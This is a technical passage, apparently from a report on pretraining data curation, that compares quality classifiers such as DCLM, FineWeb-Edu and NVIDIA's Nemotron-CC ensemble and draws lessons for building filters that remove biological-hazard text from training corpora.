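For the test, Wang and colleagues start with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They train it on another 10 billion tokens, 30% from the candidate examples and 70% from the usual mix, and compare it with a model that receives only the usual mix. This takes about 110 GPU-hours, against 1,200 for training a new model of the same size on 100 billion tokens. To check the shortcut, they used both methods to compare FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu and found similar trends. This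 supports the shortcut, but it is only one comparison.

The positive examples that passed included OpenHermes, ELI5, textbooks, synthetic educational text, selected web pages and pages that language models had rated above 4 out of 5. The filter therefore combines DCLM's approach with FineWeb-Edu's. The negatives came from several web corpora, to make the classifier less dependent on the quirks of any one. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the English text the filter selected averaged 45.9% over nine tests, compared with 44.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3% for unfiltered FineWeb. However, the new filter differed from FineWeb-Edu's in its positives, negatives and type of classifier, so we cannot tell how much testing the examples contributed.

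Wang and colleagues also retrained the classifier on its own decisions. The second version raised the average from 44.8% to 45.9%, but the third lowered it slightly. They concluded that improvement depends mainly on the original examples.

Developers of a hazard filter could similarly train a small model on candidate examples and check whether it improves at answering questions about dangerous topics. But small models often do little better than guessing on expert questions, so this test might miss examples that would teach a larger model a great deal.

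### Whether a larger classifier helps

Marin, an open project for developing language models, compared fastText with BERT, a small transformer that interprets each word in context. In *Fasttext vs BERT*, the team trained both classifiers with MMLU questions as positives and pages from DCLM's pool as negatives. They then used each classifier to select the top 10% or 20% of a set of FineWeb pages and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection.

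BERT with a 20% cut did best. On Paloma, a varied text collection, it beat fastText by about 0.015 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The team considered this difference significant and saw no real reason to keep using fastText, since they had enough compute to run BERT on all of Common Crawl. They had tested only one set of positive examples, with one run for each setting. They thought a 10% cut would probably have done best if they had started with more text. By August 2026, Marin (2026) was scoring documents with a small transformer that takes both the text and an embedding as input.

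This test isolates the effect of classifier type better than *Luxical*'s, because both classifiers learned from the same examples. The gain looks small compared with the effect of changing DCLM's positive examples, although the two experiments used different measures.

The type of classifier matters more when examples are scarce, as they usually are for hazards. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared a pretrained transformer with a classifier based on words and short character sequences. The transformer was 21 points more accurate when both were trained on 5% of the examples. With the full set of a few thousand, the difference was about one point and could have been due to chance. Pretraining has already taught the transformer that "culture" and "grow" can mean similar things, while a word-based classifier needs enough training examples of each.

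One solution is to have a better classifier label more examples. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, first trained fastText on about 6,000 pages that a large model had scored from 0 to 5, but fastText gave the right score only about 54% of the time. BERT reached 70.7% with the same pages but was too slow to use on the whole corpus. The paper therefore trained a new fastText classifier on about 480,000 of BERT's decisions to keep or discard a page. The new classifier agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new pages and ran about 90 times as fast. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because a yes-or-no decision is easier than a six-point score. It also probably overstates the classifier's true accuracy, because fastText copies BERT's mistakes.

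### Finding a topic and finding a method

For a hazard classifier, the negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. If a developer uses papers on dangerous pathogens as positives and random web pages as negatives, nearly every biological term will receive a positive weight, because hardly any of the random pages mention cells or viruses. The classifier will then flag ordinary biology textbooks. To prevent this, the negatives must include vaccine research, safety manuals and news about outbreaks.

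There is some evidence from quality filtering that difficult negatives help. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) replaced random negatives with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Many of these pages were fluent but not very useful. The new classifiers consistently selected better training text.

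However, better negative examples cannot restore information that fastText discards. The instruction "To release the gas, heat the sealed flask" shares most of its important words with the warning "Heat can release gas from the sealed flask, so store it somewhere cool." A classifier could learn to give "store" a negative weight, but instructions also explain how to store things. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which rebuilt DCLM's filter and examined its more surprising decisions, also argues that such a small model cannot capture a text's deeper coherence.

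Anthropic has tried using fastText to find hazardous text. A document's vocabulary is usually enough to identify its subject, but a safety discussion of a dangerous method may use the same words as instructions for it, and the instructions may use only the words of routine laboratory work. FastText is therefore better suited to narrowing a corpus to documents on a sensitive subject than to deciding which of them are dangerous.

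## Combining several quality classifiers: Nemotron-CC

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each keep only about a tenth of the text that reaches their classifiers. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* (2025) that this leaves too little for the longest training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. DCLM has 3.8 trillion and FineWeb-Edu 1.3 trillion, but about 80% of each is near-duplicates, because their developers removed duplicates only within parts of the collection. That leaves about 1 trillion unique tokens in DCLM and about 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. A 15-trillion-token run that took half its text from DCLM would use each unique passage about seven times, and earlier research had found diminishing returns after four passes.

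Su and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted more usable text from the same web crawl. They combined three classifiers and sorted pages into groups by quality instead of discarding every page below a single threshold.

### How the ensemble works

A set of classifiers with a rule for merging their outputs is called an ensemble. The three members of this one differ in some respects and share others:

| Classifier | Source of the labels | Training documents | Type |
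|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-based | Scores from 0 to 5 by Mixtral 8x22B | FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 rated pages | Linear regression on Snowflake embeddings |
| Nemotron-based | Scores from 0 to 5 by Nemotron-4 340B | The same 460,000 pages | Linear regression on Snowflake embeddings |
| DCLM's | Where each document came from | OpenHermes, ELI5 and ordinary web pages | fastText |

The first two classifiers are versions of FineWeb-Edu's classifier trained on ratings from different models. NVIDIA left out the original for licensing reasons, because it was trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3.

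The raw scores are not comparable. The regressions give numbers on a scale from 0 to 5, while fastText gives a probability. Even the two regressions may differ in strictness, because their annotators may. The developers therefore converted scores to ranks before merging them:

1. Each classifier scores every document.
2. For each classifier, the developers order the documents by score and cut the order into 20 equal parts, numbered 0 to 19. The top 5% of documents get a 19.
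3. Each document receives the highest of its three numbers, so its merged rank is max(r₁, r₂, r₃).
4. The developers measure how useful the documents at each merged rank are for training, and group the 20 ranks into five quality levels.

Suppose a forum answer about why bread rises gets an 11 from the Mixtral-based classifier, a 13 from the Nemotron-based one and a 19 from DCLM's. Under NVIDIA's rule, its merged rank is 19, the highest of the three, so a document needs only one high rank to score well. JQL, the multilingual method described earlier, also compared classifiers by percentile but kept a document only if all three ranked it highly.

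For step four, Su and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. For each rank they tested, they trained it on 50 billion more, with 34% from documents at that rank and 66% from the usual mix. Rank 19 did much better than the others. Ranks 12 to 18 differed only marginally, and average scores for the top eight ranks spanned about one point. Su and colleagues still gave rank 18 its own level, but this test gives little support for the line between "medium-high" and "medium".

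| Quality level | Merged rank | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Share of documents if all three classifiers ranked alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% | 5% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% | 30% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% | 25% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% | 35% |

The last two columns show how taking the maximum moves documents into higher levels. The comparison is rough because one column counts tokens and the other counts documents, but the top level holds more than twice the 5% it would hold if the three classifiers were identical.

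### How little the classifiers agree

Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu's original classifier with DCLM's on one Common Crawl snapshot. Together, the two classifiers selected 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both selected only 10.1% of these. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%. DCLM's classifier therefore selected only 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's did, and FineWeb-Edu's selected only 16% of DCLM's.

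The two classifiers also differ in which websites they select the most pages from. Their lists of the top thousand sites have 368 in common. Dictionaries, encyclopedias and NASA's website ranked high for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, whereas LiveJournal, the fan site Fandom and FanFiction.net ranked high for DCLM's.

Nemotron-CC concludes that combining classifiers raises the recall of high-quality documents. But recall has to be measured against a single definition of high quality, and these classifiers use different ones. FineWeb-Edu's favours school-level teaching material, while DCLM's favours clear answers and instructions. If only one of them selects a page, the other may have made a mistake, or the page may not be the kind it looks for. Comparing the selections can't show which explanation is right, so the developers trained 8-billion-parameter models on each selection from 13 snapshots,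 for 1 trillion tokens each.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's original | 8% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Mixtral-based | 9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Nemotron-based | 14% | 54.9% | 58.0% |
| DCLM's | 11% | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| The ensemble | 25% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

The ensemble's lead in average score is doubtful because it depends on Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations. The models trained on DCLM's and the Nemotron-based selections scored about 34% on it, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while the other three scored about 46%. Without this test, DCLM's average would be 61.5%, slightly above the ensemble's 61.1%. The ensemble's advantage in quantity is much clearer. It found more than twice as much text as DCLM's classifier, and that text was about as good for training.

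### The headline results, and what produced them

The full Nemotron-CC corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens. About 4.4 trillion are unique tokens of real web text, four times as many as in DCLM, and the remaining 1.9 trillion come from crawled pages that a language model rewrote, for example as questions and answers. The developers also released a 1.1-trillion-token high-quality subset, about half of it rewritten. They compared both with the older corpora by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, 73% of which came from the corpus being tested.

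| Corpus | Unique real tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 1.0 | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 4.4 | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 0.6 | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The high-quality subset beat DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU, and the full corpus roughly matched DCLM. In a longer run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3% in the same test setup. But NVIDIA's model averaged only half a point higher across ten tests, and Llama did slightly better on six of them.

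The ensemble accounts for only part of these results. The fourfold increase in real text comes largely from keeping the lower quality levels, which developers can give less weight in training. The high and medium-high levels together hold just over 1 trillion tokens, about as many as DCLM.

Some of the extra high-quality text came from changes made before the ensemble ran. On 13 snapshots, the developers switched to a different tool for extracting web text and stopped applying simple rules, such as those that reject pages with odd formatting. FineWeb-Edu's classifier then classified 127 billion tokens as high-quality, up from 80 billion. The rules alone had been removing 18% of the high-quality text. In the final pipeline, the rules apply only to pages that the ensemble ranks lower.

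Rewriting probably accounts for much of the gain on MMLU. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares 7-billion-parameter models trained for 140 billion tokens on different parts of Nemotron-CC. The model trained only on real text scored 28.8% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the one trained only on rewritten text scored 55.4%. The gap was smaller on an average of ten tests, with 55.6% for real text and 60.6% for rewritten text. Text in the form of questions and answers evidently helps a small model with a multiple-choice test, regardless of how good the filter that chose the original pages was.

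It is also unclear whether taking the maximum is the best way to merge the ranks. Su and colleagues had the time and resources to try only one strategy. One of their 1-trillion-token runs took about 41,000 GPU-hours, so testing several merging rules this way would have taken a lot of compute.

### What later Nemotron corpora changed

NVIDIA kept the ensemble for its later models and mostly changed the input data and how it used the best pages. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the second version of the corpus added eight snapshots processed with the same pipeline, and a newer model did most of the new rewriting. The developers had no quality classifiers they trusted for text in 15 other languages, so they used simple rules. They had to switch some of these off because the rules rejected too much good text in particular languages.

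For the next version, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers tried to get more English text by translating web pages from nine languages, including Chinese, German and Japanese, and keeping the pages that the ensemble ranked high or medium-high. After training had started, they noticed that advertisements and everyday conversations were getting high scores. For the public release, they had a language model filter the text again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test results.

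The developers do not explain the high scores. One likely reason is that all three classifiers had learned from ordinary English text, and machine translation can turn poorly written pages into polished English. The merging rule also makes such failures more likely, because a wrongly high rank from any one classifier is enough to put a page in the top level. A hazard filter could fail similarly on text unlike its training data, such as translations or scanned laboratory notes.

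The same release extended rewriting to the medium-high pages of 110 snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe larger models that continue to use the scheme. Ultra has 550 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and rewritten web text from the medium, medium-high and high levels made up about 49% of its first training phase and 38% of its second. In NVIDIA's public guide to the pipeline, *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, developers still score documents with an ensemble, sort them into 20 ranks and rewrite those at ranks 18 and 19.

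### Flagging on either classifier, or on both

Developers could merge hazard classifiers in much the same way, flagging a document if any classifier scores it above a fixed threshold. For two classifiers, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of hazardous documents that they miss, and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. If their mistakes are independent, the two simplest merging rules work as follows:

| Rule | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
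|---|---|---|
| Flag if either classifier does | m₁ × m₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ |
| Flag only if both do | m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

Suppose each classifier misses 10% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule misses a hazardous document only if both classifiers miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, but it wrongly flags 9.75% of harmless documents, nearly the sum of the two classifiers' rates. The "both" rule wrongly flags only 0.25% of harmless documents but misses 19% of hazardous ones.

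With three such classifiers, the "either" rule would miss 0.1% and wrongly flag 14.3%. Each extra classifier cuts the misses by a factor of ten and adds nearly five percentage points of false positives, so the rule looks very attractive to anyone who cares mainly about recall.

But developers can also raise recall by lowering the threshold of a single classifier. A fair comparison would set one classifier to the same false-positive rate as the pair, here 9.75%, and count the hazardous documents it still missed. A second classifier is worth adding only if the pair misses fewer, which depends on how often the two classifiers miss the same documents.

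### When classifiers make the same mistakes

The multiplication above holds only if, among hazardous documents, a miss by one classifier tells us nothing about whether the other will miss too. Otherwise the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + c

where c is the covariance of their misses, a measure of how much more often they fail together than they would by chance. Doctors and vets face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on tests for an intestinal disease of sheep, uses this formula for the case where either test may be positive, with a similar correction for false positives.

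Covariance is easier to interpret as a correlation, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. For two classifiers that each miss 10%, the share missed by both is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. The next table uses the same correlation for misses and false positives, and the error rates from the earlier example.

| Correlation of mistakes | "Either" rule: missed | "Either" rule: wrongly flagged | "Both" rule: missed | "Both" rule: wrongly flagged |
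|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 6.0% | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the classifiers' misses nearly triples the number of hazardous documents that get through the filter. Correlation between their false positives reduces the number of harmless documents wrongly flagged, but the two correlations need not be equal. In the worst case, the classifiers miss the same hazardous documents and wrongly flag different harmless ones.

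*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how tests depend on each other. In its example of tests that could fail at different times, a PCR test for the coronavirus works early in an infection, while antibodies may take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is often negative. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that if two tests tend to miss different patients, the "either" rule does better than independence would predict. A hazard filter might benefit similarly from combining one classifier that is good at research papers with another that is good at informal forum posts.

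Classifiers that share an annotator model are likely to miss many of the same documents. Suppose the annotator labels 5% of hazardous documents as harmless, perhaps because they read like routine laboratory notes, and two classifiers both learn to let such documents through. If each also misses 5.3% of the remaining hazardous documents, independently of the other, each misses 10% overall, as before. But the "either" rule now misses 5.3%, instead of the 1% it would miss if all their errors were independent. Adding more classifiers trained on the same labels cannot bring this below 5%.

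A test against the annotator's own labels would not reveal the problem, because the mislabelled 5% would count as harmless. The combined filter would appear to miss only 0.3% of hazardous documents.

Using different annotator models helps only as far as they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice tests and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the two best annotators may also make many of the same mistakes.

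*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Forecasting questions inflate these correlations, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Neither result measures agreement on hazardous text, but both are reasons not to assume by default that different models' errors are independent.

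The labelled documents and the type of classifier also matter. The Mixtral-based classifier was trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's, according to its documentation page, NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*. A new annotator cannot help much with kinds of text that those samples lack or that the shared embedding model does not distinguish. JQL's three classifiers, which also differed only in their annotators, ranked documents in much the same order. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers differ in labels, documents and type, and they chose mostly different pages. Part of that difference comes from their different targets, so two hazard classifiers with the same target would probably agree more.

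Classifiers can also disagree because one is worse than the other. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same labels. Their classification scores were similar, but they ranked documents quite differently, especially those the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the training data produced the most consistent improvements, which indicated that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text. In a case like this, a developer may gain more from using the better classifier alone than from merging the two.

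A developer who adds a second detector to a hazard filter, as Anthropic has tried, should therefore count the known hazardous documents that both detectors miss, rather than multiply their separate miss rates. This requires a fairly large test set. With 200 hazardous documents, a joint miss rate of 1% would mean about two misses, and even zero misses would be compatible with a true rate of around 1.5%.

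## What a quality score measures

FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers select mostly different pages, yet models trained on either selection do better on standard tests than models trained on unfiltered text. Developers call the outputs of both classifiers quality scores. Several studies of these scores have found that they depend in large part on a page's subject, style and format.

### An ideal classifier ranks text by a ratio

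DCLM's classifier, like the earlier GPT-3 filter, was trained to distinguish a trusted set of documents from ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, worked out how such a classifier would rank documents if it estimated the probability of each class perfectly.

Let T(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the trusted set, and W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the trusted set:

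s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + W(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by W(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = T(x) / W(x)

The score therefore depends only on r, the likelihood ratio, and always rises with it. A document can get a high score because it is typical of the trusted set, because it is unusual on the web, or both. Training on unequal numbers of trusted and web documents multiplies r by a constant, which changes the scores but not their order.

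Consider two documents, with invented numbers. One is a plain how-to article and the other is a step-by-step answer to a logic puzzle.

| Kind of document | Share of the trusted set | Share of the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to article | 8% | 4% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Answer to a logic puzzle | 1% | 0.05% | 20 | 0.95 |

The puzzle answer ranks higher, although how-to articles are eight times as common in the trusted set. If the developer keeps only documents with a ratio above 5, the filtered corpus will contain no how-to articles. A model trained on it may be bad at predicting a substantial part of the text the developer chose as good examples.

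Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect when they filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, using several trusted sets and a range of thresholds, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, but the models first got better at predicting the trusted set and then got worse. With two of the trusted sets, strict filtering left models worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. Both measures improved together only when the classifier used ARC-Easy itself as the trusted set.

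To find out why, the researchers split one trusted set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top-scoring part, which is least like the web, and sharply worsened predictions of the bottom-scoring part. In effect, the classifier was filtering the trusted set as well as the web, and the part it favoured happened to be the one most like the ARC-Easy test.

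They also tried sampling web pages so that the selection as a whole matched the trusted set. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the test.

In another experiment, the trusted set was the top 20% of the web corpus, as ranked by an earlier classifier. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text filtered twice reached 53.8%. The result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering can help, but it is weaker evidence about how filtered text compares with documents that people chose.

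Finally, the researchers asked whether the score measures general quality. If it did, they reasoned, training on better text should also help a model predict worse text. This mostly held when they degraded documents by shuffling their words, but not when the classifier ranked the text, which suggests that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. They conclude that quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text at scale.

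### The same page in Wikipedia's style

The derivation does not cover FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which predicts a language model's ratings instead of a document's source. The rubric for those ratings covers educational value, so changing only a page's style should have a limited effect on its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, using 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They instructed Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two similar ones from Nemotron-CC.

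| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that passed a threshold of 3 only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral-based | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-based | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but even 6% is large for a filter this selective. The classifier kept about 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's random sample, so another 6% would nearly double the amount of text that passes. Rewriting also raised the average score in all 26 subject areas tested, with 20,000 pages sampled from each.

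Some of this increase may be legitimate. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives points for coherent, well-organised text with little irrelevant material, and tidying a rambling page may make it more useful for teaching. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information, and the researchers acknowledge that the rewrites contain inaccuracies. The experiment shows that presentation can change the filter's decision, but it doesn't measure how many of the new decisions are wrong.

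To see whether the problem started with the annotator model, the researchers asked master's students to rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 5. This suggests that the classifier scores documents too high partly because it learned from the annotator's inflated scores.

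But the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. The researchers picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then balanced the sample across the annotator's scores. High scores were therefore much more common than in a random sample, where Llama gives only about 2% of pages a 4 or 5. Any noisy rater's highest scores include many that are too high by chance, so a second rater would tend to score those pages lower even if neither was biased.

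### How much a filter's choice of topics explains

A filter that scores science pages above shopping pages changes the mix of subjects in a corpus, even if it doesn't distinguish good science pages from bad ones. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the benefit of quality filtering comes from this change. Their system, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They built it much like the filters they studied, using Llama 3.1 to label a sample of pages and a 140-million-parameter classifier to extend the labels to a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

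The test had three steps:

1. They applied a quality filter and recorded the share of the selected text in each combination of topic and format.
2. They returned to the unfiltered corpus and picked pages at random within each combination, in the same proportions.
3. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on both selections, using 29 billion tokens each, and compared their test scores.

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests | Share of the filter's average gain |
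|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30.3% | 51.6% | – |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 34.3% | 54.2% | 100% |
| Random pages in the same mix | 33.2% | 53.8% | 84% |
| DCLM's filter | 33.4% | 55.1% | 100% |
| Random pages in the same mix | 32.0% | 52.8% | 35% |

For FineWeb-Edu, the mix of topics and formats alone produced 84% of the average gain and 73% of the gain on MMLU, compared with 35% and 56% for DCLM. DCLM's filter evidently relies more on choosing particular pages within each category. It also keeps more comment sections, creative writing, and text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's does.

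The 84% is a rough estimate, because the whole gain was only 2.6 points and small training runs vary by chance. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also does more than detect topics. Models trained on its selection predicted a held-out sample of web text much worse than models trained on random pages in the same mix (a perplexity of 14.7 versus 12.9). The classifier must therefore be selecting unusual pages within each category, even though this adds little to the test scores.

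The best mix also depends on the test, so what counts as "quality" depends partly on which tests developers use to choose their data. Wettig and colleagues searched for mixes to suit particular tests. The mix for MMLU contained far more science and technology than the web does, and more history and health. The mix for HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, had more text about hobbies, fashion and beauty. Combining these preferences and then applying FineWeb-Edu's filter within each category raised the average score from 54.2% to 56.2%.

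### Pages that look like test questions

Filters that select text suited to tests may also select copies of the tests. *Gaperon* hid 35 test questions, with their answer choices and solutions, among 99,965 documents from FineWeb and ranked the whole collection with four quality classifiers. Of these questions, 15 came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (very difficult science questions).

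DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently. The developers' own classifier, whose rubric covers accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness, showed no strong preference for them.

If a filter keeps a share K of all documents and a share H of some particular kind, that kind becomes H/K times as common in the filtered corpus. For example, a filter that keeps the top 5% of documents, including every leaked test question, makes those questions 100% / 5% = 20 times as common.

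*Gaperon* suggests that the classifiers' training data explains the rankings. FineWeb-Edu's rubric favours teaching material, which includes exercises and worked solutions, while DCLM's positive examples are mostly questions with direct answers. The experiment used only 35 questions, so it cannot measure these preferences precisely, and it does not show how many leaked questions were in the web text to begin with. The DCLM paper had already ruled out copied questions as the reason for its gain on MMLU.

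Avoiding this preference can lower test scores. The *Gaperon* models scored lower on standard tests than most models of similar size, but a language model judge tended to prefer text written by the versions trained mainly on this filtered data. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the filter had failed.

### How a hazard filter could learn the wrong thing

A hazard filter could also learn to recognise a subject or a style instead of danger, depending on which harmless examples it is trained on. Suppose papers full of virology terms make up 50% of the hazardous training examples, 20% of general biology papers and 0.01% of web pages. If the harmless examples are random web pages, the likelihood ratio for such papers is 50 / 0.01 = 5,000. If the harmless examples are general biology papers, the ratio is 50 / 20 = 2.5, so the terms are only weak evidence of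 danger.

Style can also make a classifier miss hazardous text. Suppose casual forum posts make up 1% of the hazardous examples and 20% of the harmless ones. Casual style then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which is evidence that a post is harmless. An ideal classifier would weigh the whole text and still flag a casual post containing dangerous instructions, but a real classifier trained on few such posts may rely on the style and let it through.

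O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, faced both problems when they built a filter for text related to biological threats. Their hazardous examples were 24,453 papers linked to WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Their harmless examples included 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all of this text came from scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge could also appear on the web in lectures, news articles or exam questions. So they had a small language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the harmless ones. They also added labelled pages from DCLM's corpus.

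The rewriting may have introduced another shortcut. Hazardous documents made up 34% of the filter's training data but 71% of the rewritten documents, because the researchers rewrote far fewer harmless papers. If the rewriting model has a recognisable style, the filter could have learned to treat that style as a sign of hazardous content. There is no evidence that it did, but rewriting equal shares of both classes would remove the correlation between style and hazard.

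Labels can also separate a text's subject from its danger. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents HarmFormer, a classifier that labels web pages "safe", "topical" or "toxic" in each of five categories of harm. The "topical" label is for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. A similar label for CBRN text would cover vaccine research and histories of weapons programmes. The annotator model would still have to apply it correctly, but developers could see how often the classifier confuses topical text with dangerous text.

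Developers could adapt Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment to test a hazard filter. They could rewrite known hazardous documents in several styles, keeping the content the same, and count how many fall below the threshold. They could also rewrite harmless laboratory instructions in the style of the hazardous examples and count how many the filter flags. They would have to run the test in a secure setting, and experts would need to check that the rewritten hazardous documents had kept their dangerous details.

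### Whether quality filters concentrate dangerous text

Quality filters may also affect how much dangerous text a model sees. Suppose a crawl of 10 billion pages contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and a quality filter keeps 10% of all pages but 30% of the hazardous ones. The filter removes 70,000 hazardous pages but triples the share of pages that are hazardous. A developer who trains on 500 million randomly chosen pages would therefore include about 15,000 hazardous pages if they came from the filtered corpus, compared with about 5,000 from the original crawl.

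The claim that real quality filters do this to dual-use text is an inference from mostly indirect evidence. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increase the shares of health, science and academic writing, to varying degrees. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified 50 million documents from each of several corpora by subject. The three largest of their 26 subject areas made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 26.5% of their own corpus, which they designed to be more varied.

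Biomedical text can score particularly high on educational scales. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) reports educational scores for paragraphs from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Of the paragraphs labelled biomedical, 75.3% scored 4, compared with 2.1% of those labelled "other". In FineWeb-Edu's sample of random web pages, 1.7% scored 4. Single paragraphs from papers are not comparable with whole web pages, so the size of this difference is weak evidence of how FineWeb-Edu's filter would treat biomedical text.

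*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes an older quality classifier that gave low scores to PubMed and other academic text, so quality filters don't always favour such text. Filtering with that classifier would probably have made it rarer. The paper warns that filters of this kind may remove a lot of useful specialised writing. Even FineWeb-Edu's rubric aims at school level, so a detailed laboratory protocol for a virus might fail it while a general article about the same virus passed. The filter could then increase the share of biology in the corpus but reduce the share of the most dangerous biology pages.

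In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) directly measured how quality filtering affects other kinds of harmful text, and concluded that "quality is not a proxy of safety". They rebuilt GPT-3's type of filter and applied it to Common Crawl sentences that mention named people, counting a sentence as harmful if word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it. With web pages linked from Reddit as the trusted set, the filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the harmful ones, so harmful sentences were 1.26 times as common after filtering. With Wikipedia as the trusted set, it kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the harmful ones.

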